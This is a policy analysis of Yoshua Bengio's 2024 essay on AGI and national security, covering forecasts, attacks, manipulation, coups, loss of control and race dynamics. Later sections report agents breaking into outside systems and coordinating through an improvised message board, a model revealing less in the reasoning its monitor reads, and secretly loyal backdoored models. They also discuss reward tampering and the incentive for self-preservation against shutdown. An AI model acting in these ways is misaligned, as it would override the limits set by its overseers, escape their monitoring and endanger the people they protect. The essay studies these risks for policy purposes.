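# Yoshua Bengio's essay on artificial general intelligence and national and international security

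## What the essay is and what it assumes about AI progress

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a short policy paper published in October 2024, Yoshua Bengio considers what happens to the security of states if AI systems match and then overtake human abilities. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. He chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published by the British science ministry, DSIT (2024). Since June 2025 he has led LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to work on safer kinds of AI.

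Bengio's paper came out on 16 October 2024 in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024), a collection on AI and national security. According to a member's column in Arab News, the group consists of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists who meet every summer to discuss one security problem. In 2024 the problem was AI, and the organisers asked how the United States could use it to advance its interests amid competition with China, Russia, Iran and others, while working with allies to reduce the worst risks. Most of the other contributors were people like the former defence secretary Mark Esper and General David Petraeus. Bengio's paper fits the second half of the organisers' question much better than the first, and its main text never names China, Russia, Iran or the United States.

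Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder might be a state, a company, one person or the ASI itself.

Bengio argues that AGI may be only years away and that, because it could do AI research, ASI might follow soon after. Whoever controls the first ASI, or the ASI itself if nobody controls it, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He sorts the dangers into attacks by adversaries, manipulation of democracies, concentration of power and loss of human control. He thinks racing to build AGI before an adversary does might help with the attacks but would worsen the other three. He therefore recommends that governments pay for safety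 research, take more control of the leading laboratories, share the governance of AGI between countries, and develop ways to verify compliance with a treaty.

Near the start of this chain, Bengio writes that AGI would have human-level autonomy "by definition", given access to a command line on its own servers, but the definition above doesn't mention autonomy. A system could answer every question as well as a human expert and never act on its own. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, had already described AI that cannot act autonomously as safer, though much less profitable. His claim is really a prediction that companies and armies will build AI that acts because they will want it. That seems right, but someone could still decide otherwise.

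### The two versions

Bengio posted the paper on his blog two weeks later. The blog's feed, which the relay service RSS Parrot preserves, dates the post to 30 October 2024. Most of the text is identical, but several edits matter.

The essay's largest assumptions concern timing. The Aspen text has AGI arriving in perhaps "a few years or a decade" and offers no forecast that a reader could later check. In the blog version, Bengio adds that over 20% of forecasters on the website Metaculus predict AGI before 2027, but he concedes that research obstacles could delay it "by many years or even decades". Given this uncertainty, he appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that a plausible catastrophe deserves action before anyone has proved it likely. This strengthens the essay because even a reader who expects AGI in 2045 has reason to take it seriously. But falling behind a hostile power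 is also a plausible catastrophe, and the precautionary principle alone doesn't settle whether a government should guard against that or against the dangers of AGI itself.

Other edits are smaller. "Clearly, the potential benefits are tremendous" becomes "It is plausible that the potential benefits would be tremendous". The Aspen text warns against any ASI acquiring a decisive strategic advantage, and the blog text adds "and those who control it", which better fits the worry about concentrated power. A new sentence discusses how treaties could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian regimes that fear losing the race. Bengio describes them as "willing to do anything to lose their power", but presumably means *not* to lose it.

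Neither version seems to have drawn a response. A search for the title on the open web and among preprints found no reply, review or citation that names the essay, though it could have missed a passing mention in a forum thread or a newspaper. The closest match was RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a separate set of papers on how competition for AGI, mainly between the United States and China, could affect stability. Many people have argued about Bengio's claims because those claims were already in wide circulation.

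### From AGI to ASI by way of automated research

The essay's urgency depends heavily on one skill, the ability to do AI research. If a company built a system that matched the few best researchers in a leading laboratory, it would need tens of thousands of GPUs (AI chips) to train the system, but only once. It could then run many copies in parallel, which Bengio estimates would equal hundreds of thousands of automated workers. Those workers would improve AI, and the step from AGI to ASI would take between a few months and a few years "according to some experts", though the footnote lists only one, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*.

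Mitre (2025) soon put a slightly different version of the idea to a US Senate subcommittee. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, as capable as the top 1% of humans, at the touch of a button.

Programming and research require different skills, however, so this is one step in the chain that could fail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a separate milestone for each. Its "Automated Coder" is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The main difference between the two is judgement about which experiments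 are worth running. A model gets quick feedback on code, which either passes its tests or fails them, but feedback on research judgement can take months.

Bengio's assumption about copying is also weak. Going from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands of workers implies roughly ten workers per chip, and he gives no calculation for this. The ratio depends on how much computing each copy needs while it thinks. Bengio points to OpenAI's o1 as a sign of progress, but o1 is trained to deliberate at length before answering, which takes more computing. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) paid $42.12 to run the preview version of o1 on 100 planning problems, compared with $0.65 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Prices are only a rough guide to computing use, and they tend to fall. Still, the deliberation that makes a copy good enough to do research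 also limits how many copies a company can afford. A hundred thousand copies of one model also share the same blind spots, so they are worth less than a hundred thousand different people.

Then there are the experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and extra workers don't make a training run finish sooner. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for runs, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

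$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If a quarter of the project's original time is spent waiting and everything else becomes a hundred times faster, the project goes a little under four times as fast. Even an infinitely fast workforce would make it only four times as fast.

How much this matters depends on whether progress comes from ideas or from computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Bengio cites on this point. They fitted a formula to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. Better algorithms are counted as if they increased the model's size and data each year. On this measure, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.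 This fast rate supports Bengio, but growth in computing power contributed even more to performance over the same period.

Later work suggests that a shortage of chips would hamper an automated workforce even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much particular innovations help at different training scales. At a very small scale, about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only about 7.9 times over the LSTM, an older type of network. The gains grow with scale, and at 2023 levels of computing, the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of them (on a logarithmic scale). If that pattern holds, a huge automated staff restricted to small experiments would discard some of its best ideas because they would look mediocre at that scale. Someone on Bengio's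 side could answer that better researchers learn more from each experiment, or that a staff this large would sooner find the next advance as important as the transformer, and neither paper rules that out.

Bengio gives the least support for the last step, from faster research to ASI. Problems may get harder as the easy ones run out. If they get harder faster than the automated researchers improve, progress will speed up only temporarily. He does say there is "no guarantee" any of this will happen.

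The premise is no longer purely hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. So AI already accelerates AI research, and did so before anyone had a system that could replace the researchers. Whether that speed-up grows from 1.7 times to 10 times depends on the bottlenecks above.

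### Two figures that need correcting

Bengio supports the claim that AI is learning to plan by citing "o1's progress" on "simple solvable planning problems (35.5% to 97.8% on Blocksworld)". Blocksworld is a set of puzzles about restacking blocks into a target arrangement. The 35.5% is GPT-4o's score (213 of 600 puzzles) and only the 97.8% is o1-preview's (587 of 600), though Bengio's wording suggests that both are o1's. The best earlier model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, scored 62.6%, so o1-preview improved on the previous best by about 35 percentage points, compared with the 62 points between Bengio's two figures. The comparison with GPT-4o is defensible if, as Valmeekam and colleagues guessed, OpenAI built o1 on a modified GPT-4o, because it would then isolate what the new training added.

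A bigger problem is Bengio's inference that o1's score "could soon open the door to better long-term planning". The 600 puzzles have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. On 110 larger puzzles, which need 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.63%. It solved 37.3% of the ordinary puzzles when the researchers disguised them by replacing the words with random strings. Given 100 puzzles with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 originals in about a quarter of a second each. In October 2024, the source Bengio cited was evidence of a large improvement on short problems and continued failure on long ones. His guess about the direction of progress has held up much better than the evidence he gave for it, if METR is even roughly right about how much research work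 AI now does.

Bengio's other figure is an "exponential increase in global AI R&D investments well into the trillions of dollars", but the footnote cites a paper by Ho and colleagues on training algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a better source for checking the figure. It puts global corporate investment in AI at $253 billion in 2024, the year of the essay, and $582 billion in 2025. The yearly totals from 2013 to 2024 add up to about $1.6 trillion, including acquisitions and share offerings, much of which is not research in any ordinary sense. The count leaves out large technology companies' internal spending and most Chinese state funding. Even so, "well into the trillions" was too high for research spending in 2024, though investment was growing, and the growth is what Bengio's argument depends on.

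### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

The shortest timelines now come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Their forecasts have shifted a lot in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change. After METR's estimate, by 10 November, they all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that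 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. Their forecast could also move back, since it shifted this far on a single estimate with wide error bars.

Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect AGI later than the early arrival Bengio had quoted. Their median date was reportedly February 2033 as of early September, though this is thinly sourced, coming from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

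The 2027 and 2033 dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The timing matters for Bengio's remedies because he writes that the institutional and legal changes he wants "could take years to develop, negotiate and implement". If AGI comes in 2033, there may be time for that. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments would have had to start before the essay appeared, or would now have to slow AI development to give themselves time.

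## Four security threats: attack, manipulation, concentrated power and loss of control

Bengio writes that attackers could use advanced AI for mass destruction before AGI exists, and that political campaigns already contained deepfakes in 2024. His predictions about attacks and manipulation can now be compared with two years of evidence. Concentrated power and loss of control depend much more on ASI, which nobody has built, so assessing his predictions about them relies more on argument.

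### Attacks by adversaries

A model that can plan and carry out difficult technical work could let any small group that obtains it attempt attacks that used to require a state's specialists. Bengio is concerned with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. His main evidence is that OpenAI raised its CBRN rating from "low" to "medium" with o1. He describes "medium" as the highest level at which company policy allowed a release.

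In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below *after mitigation*, meaning with the company's safeguards in place. It could therefore have released a more dangerous model if it judged that the safeguards lowered the score enough. The rating for o1 was fairly mild. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, but non-experts couldn't use it to create one. The forum post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* objects that results from experts don't settle whether a novice would benefit, since novices need a different kind of help.

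OpenAI removed the ceiling in April 2025. Under the revised policy, "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do, and the company may release a model at either level if it considers the safeguards sufficient. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, with stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may work, but a limit is weak protection if a company can rewrite it as its models approach it. That weakness is a better argument for the public control Bengio wants than the o1 rating was.

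An outside test supports the Critical rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count.

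The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face the safeguards, and a well-run company would have people looking for intruders. But Bengio is worried about a state that steals the model or trains one like it, and such a state could also run it without safeguards.

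Real attackers have also started using AI. In early 2026, Bengio pointed the newsletter Transformer to a group, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025. His warning about cyberattacks has held up well. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner because nobody can run the equivalent of Zero Energy for a pandemic, so his warning about mass casualties still rests mostly on trends in scientific ability.

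### Manipulation of democracies

Bengio expects AI to learn to change people's minds better than humans can, first through personalised messages and later through planned campaigns. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4 became substantially more persuasive than a human when given the subject's Facebook page. He had made the same point in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he called the result a "red flag".

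Francesco Salvi and colleagues, several of them at the Swiss university EPFL, tested how persuasive GPT-4 is in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Their 900 participants filled in a questionnaire and then debated an assigned topic online, against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, but GPT-4 never saw anyone's Facebook page. With the participant's details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means that when GPT-4 and the human weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

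The experiment was small for measuring what personalisation adds, and a much larger one found that it adds little. This limits how much the correction helps Bengio, even though six facts are much less than a Facebook page. In the larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Personalisation changed the models' persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Extra training for persuasion increased it by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because they worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims.

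Bengio was probably wrong about personalisation but right that developers were "only one small step away" from using specialised training to make models far more persuasive. He suggested that a malicious actor could use the open model Llama 3.1. Hackenburg and colleagues trained its smallest version to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

It is harder to say whether any of this threatens democracy. In the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a lot for one conversation, but the researchers had recruited the participants, whereas a campaign must first persuade voters to talk to a chatbot. The effects may also partly cancel out if both sides use the technology. Manipulation is much more dangerous when one side controls the best models or the platforms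 that carry them.

OpenAI tracks this risk less formally than it used to. It rated o1 "medium" for persuasion, but its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the revised policy, uses three other categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Concentrated power

Bengio thinks that whoever controls the first ASI could use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. This could happen between countries or within one. Even someone who isn't unusually wicked might do this if they feared a rival would do the same, because acting first would look like self-defence. Each side could sincerely reason this way about the other.

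Bengio also argues that modern democracy grew up with postal systems and newspapers, when no single person could easily defeat a majority that could communicate and coordinate. He says ASI could end this balance, but doesn't explain how.

The argument leaves out rulers' dependence on other people's work. A dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep records and engineers to run the power stations, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems do the soldiers' and officials' work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The majority can still communicate, but it has less work to withhold, so strikes and mutinies stop working. AI surveillance could make even a protest hard to organise.

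Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked this out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and not to the law.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which it would keep when governments and armies deployed it.
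- A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Someone who tampers with a model once gives every copy the same secret loyalty. This has no good human equivalent, because a conspirator who wants ten thousand officers has to recruit them, and any one of them might reveal the plot.

Their scenarios are easier to believe than the global version of Bengio's threat because they don't require one country to overpower the world. In a self-coup, a head of government who came to office lawfully seizes unlawful power. That leader already commands the army and the police, so AI only has to remove the remaining dependence on people who might refuse orders. The main weakness of these scenarios is that the state must first hand much of its work to AI, especially in the armed forces. That should take years, which gives legislators time to require that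 military AI systems refuse unlawful orders before those systems are in place.

Better control of AI would not remove this danger and could make it worse. A system that reliably does what its owner wants would not go rogue, but it would be well suited to helping its owner stage a coup. Bengio wrote in July 2024 that even if someone discovered how to control an ASI, the institutions to prevent its abuse "would still be missing".

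How much a first mover would gain internationally depends partly on how far behind its rivals are. In April 2026, Bengio estimated that China's leading models were roughly six months behind American ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this might not hold for the bigger jumps made by later closed models such as Mythos Preview.

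A six-month lead is not obviously decisive, but it becomes much larger if AI speeds up the leader's research first. Suppose the leader reaches some threshold six months early and then progresses *m* times as fast as before. When the follower reaches the same threshold, the leader is ahead by 6*m* months of ordinary progress. That is about ten months at the 1.7-times speed-up that forecasters derived from METR's estimate for Anthropic, and five years at a tenfold speed-up. Bengio's case for a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends almost entirely on how much AI accelerates AI research.

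Even five years of progress in software might not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. The leader would have to find submarines, intercept missiles or disable command systems built to survive attack, and most of this requires hardware that takes time to manufacture. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but didn't prevent the Soviet Union from getting them. It might have acted differently if it could have stopped the Soviet programme without mass killing. A sufficiently good cyberattack might give the leader in ASI that option, but nobody has shown that such an attack is possible, and a rival that expected one would have good reason to disconnect its weapons systems further. Global dominance by the first holder of ASI seems to be the least supported part of the threat.

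Claude Mythos is a small, real example of exclusive access. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and in April 2026 it gave access only to a small group of firms so that they could secure their systems first. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the initial firms were all American and that the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" and objected to private individuals "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

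He had a point about who was deciding, but the episode doesn't look much like the seizure of power in his essay. Anthropic used its lead for defence. It was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain threat, so the firm with the most powerful model did not control its own government. Its lead did not last long either. Around the start of May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish.

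Short leads in AI limit the power of whoever is ahead, but they also put dangerous capabilities into more hands. Bengio told Nolan that open models could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos, because users can remove the safeguards. Governments that rely on rivals catching up quickly to prevent concentrated power therefore accept more risk of attack. Bengio told Transformer that the risks of AI monopolies, and of politicians who might use AI against their opponents, get less attention than they deserve.

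### Loss of control

An ASI might also hold power itself. In the simplest case Bengio describes, someone deliberately tells it to preserve itself, perhaps because they want AI to replace humanity. He thinks self-preservation could also emerge from an ordinary goal.

Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. An agent with a long-term goal is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Let *g* be its chance of success if it keeps running and *h* its chance if someone switches it off. If resisting would cut the probability of shutdown by *d* but cost it *c* in its chance of success, resistance pays when

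$$d(g-h) > c$$

The formula does not depend on the agent fearing death. The argument fails when *g* and *h* are almost equal, as when the task is nearly finished or another system will complete it. It also fails when *c* is large, as when overseers would probably catch the agent and stop it. Greater ability makes the problem worse, because a more capable agent can achieve more by continuing and has better ways to resist.

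Bengio's other mechanism concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful behaviour. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described the danger in *AI Magazine* in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that it should improve the world, or that it should make the camera read a high number. Both conclusions fit its training. A clever agent could test them by putting a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the paper earns it a high reward, its best plan is to control the camera and keep humans from ever taking it back.

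This requires an agent that plans for future reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, Alex Turner argued that training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward and needn't produce a system that wants reward. That is a serious objection to treating the outcome as a mathematical certainty, but it is less reassuring about what the system will want instead.

Bengio also appeals to expert opinion. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, Katja Grace and colleagues found that "between 37.8% and 51.4%" gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The figure is a range because Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways, and the share varied with the wording. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, but 10% when the question specified that humans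 had been unable to control it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that these numbers are loose impressions. They show that concern is common among AI researchers, but they are weak evidence of the actual probability.

The agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence for at least part of the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's technical report, which also describes access to other outside systems. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents coordinating through an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

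The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts, all unsuccessful and with no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of them to an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had disabled some safeguards and deliberately connected the agents to the internet. According to Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do there.

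None of this was a full loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. AISI ended its tests once it detected the activity. The agents in these accounts were trying to complete the tasks they had been given, not fighting for survival. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's system because this helps with its task is treating a boundary as an obstacle, and by Omohundro's reasoning an off switch is also an obstacle to completing the task. The June alert also matters because humans had the information and the power to intervene but misjudged the situation.

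The evidence on newer models is mixed. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But it was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to monitor it. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) sums up Bengio's view in its title, but in the interview he attributes the phrase "we're losing control" to AI companies and says he had long expected this.

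Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the whole framework in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), which responds to claims about AGI in general rather than to Bengio's essay. He argues that no machine can have unlimited or truly general intelligence, that people wrongly attribute human motives such as self-preservation to machines, and that superior calculation doesn't bring unlimited physical power. He thinks the idea of AGI distracts governments from regulating particular uses of AI.

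Bengio had replied to similar doubts a year earlier, writing that a system's abilities matter whether or not its intelligence is "true" or resembles ours. He added that it needn't match every human ability, because matching the best AI researchers would be enough to accelerate everything else. These are good answers to the complaint about generality, and Omohundro's argument is a good answer to the one about human motives, because it doesn't depend on an AI having any. Mueller's point about physical power is much stronger. In Bengio's worst case, an AI eliminates humans only after it has reduced its dependence on them, for example through robotic manufacturing, and he expects AGI to speed up robotics research. But factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and as long as an AI needs people to run them, people can withhold their labour.

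## Why the essay says everyone could lose a race to AGI

The obvious response for a government that fears hostile states will get AGI is to get it first. Bengio thinks this would guard against attack but "could greatly increase" the other three dangers, and he ends by warning that "this is a race where everyone could lose".

Bengio spends only one sentence on his central claim that everyone could lose a race to AGI, but the rest of the essay suggests reasons for it. Pressure to be first makes developers careless, which could produce a rogue AI. Fear of a rival gives leaders an excuse to use artificial superintelligence to increase their own power. The claim has the least support on manipulation, because Bengio gives no separate reason why racing would make it worse. One possible reason is that a government in a hurry would probably be reluctant to restrict its own AI companies.

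Some evidence supports the essay's point about carelessness. In RAND's collection on the AGI race, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also found that outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model in 2025, while in 2023 companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that better testing procedures explain some of the change.

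In July 2024, three months before the essay, Bengio called the rivalry between the United States and China a "tragic dilemma", because he prefers democracies to autocracies and worries that AGI could help autocrats stay in power, or even rule the world. But a rogue ASI would not stop at national borders, and if humans lost control, it would no longer matter which political system had built it. He feared that leaders would misjudge these dangers. Centuries of war have made an adversary's supremacy easy to imagine, while loss of control still sounds speculative, so leaders may worry more about an adversary even if loss of control is the greater danger.

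### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, four months before Bengio's essay. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that artificial superintelligence (ASI) "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If that is right and China will build ASI anyway, American restraint would affect only who gets it.

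Aschenbrenner also responds to the worry about loss of control, arguing that racing early lets a country be cautious later because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". On his view, a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make its systems safe, whereas a country one month ahead can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) criticises this passage.

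Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The following month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, mention two more arguments for it in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

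This is a serious case, and the point about leads is its best part. But it depends on the leader keeping its lead and being willing to give some of it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, while only level five would keep out a determined, well-funded state. A rival that steals the model removes most of the lead at once. Racing also reduces the time researchers have to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, by half if AI develops twice as fast.

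Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, defends speed for a different reason. In her chapter for RAND, she argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period and leave less time for miscalculation. AGI could then help leaders predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

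Kreps's chapter is a better argument for openness than for racing. She assumes that governments and rival companies can roughly track each other's progress, for example from published test results and the size of computing facilities. But a race gives them a reason to hide that progress, and she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may put itself at a disadvantage. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would shorten it only a little.

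### Threatening rival projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that ASI might be decisive but don't want anyone to race for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that made a bid for ASI would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every major power believed this, none would have much reason to begin.

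The main objection to deterrence is that missile strikes, meant as a last resort, might become the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state-backed project could use its own AI systems to find and repair security flaws, and could guard its buildings against saboteurs. A government that wrongly believed a rival was close to ASI might then risk war by bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. The cyberattack results of 2026 don't settle whether these defences would work, since a model that can break into a hardened network can also help to defend one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright, because a race could lead to the same war.

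### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many advocates of racing think it is the right choice whatever the rival does. This would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent that view with payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously.

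These payoffs don't separately account for the possibility that ASI escapes everyone's control. Suppose, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, that each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| Risk of catastrophe | Own choice | If the other side holds back | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
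| 10% in any race | Hold back | 3 | −2 |
| | Race | 2 | 0 |
| 10% if one side races, 25% if both do | Hold back | 3 | −2 |
| | Race | 2 | −3 |

With a 10% risk in any race, a side that races alone expects 4 minus a tenth of 20, which is 2. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, so neither wants to race alone. But if the other side races, joining in gives 0 and staying out gives −2. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to do what the other does. If a mutual race instead carries a 25% risk, joining in gives −3 and staying out still gives −2. Restraint is then best whatever the other side does, so neither needs to trust the other.

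More generally, let *p* be the risk when one side races and *q* the risk when both do. With these payoffs, a side will hold back if its rival does whenever *p* is above 5%. It will hold back against a rival that is already racing only if

$$q - p > 0.1$$

The second condition depends only on how much danger the second racer adds, not on how dangerous racing is overall. If the risk were 50% however many sides raced, joining would give −8 and staying out −10, so a leader who expected even odds of disaster would still join. Warning leaders that ASI is dangerous is therefore not enough. Bengio also needs them to trust their rivals or to believe that a second racer makes disaster much more likely. Brundage's evidence that competition leads companies to cut corners supports the second belief, though it doesn't show whether the added risk is one percentage point or twenty. Aschenbrenner's argument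 implies the opposite, since he thinks a careful American project would make disaster less likely.

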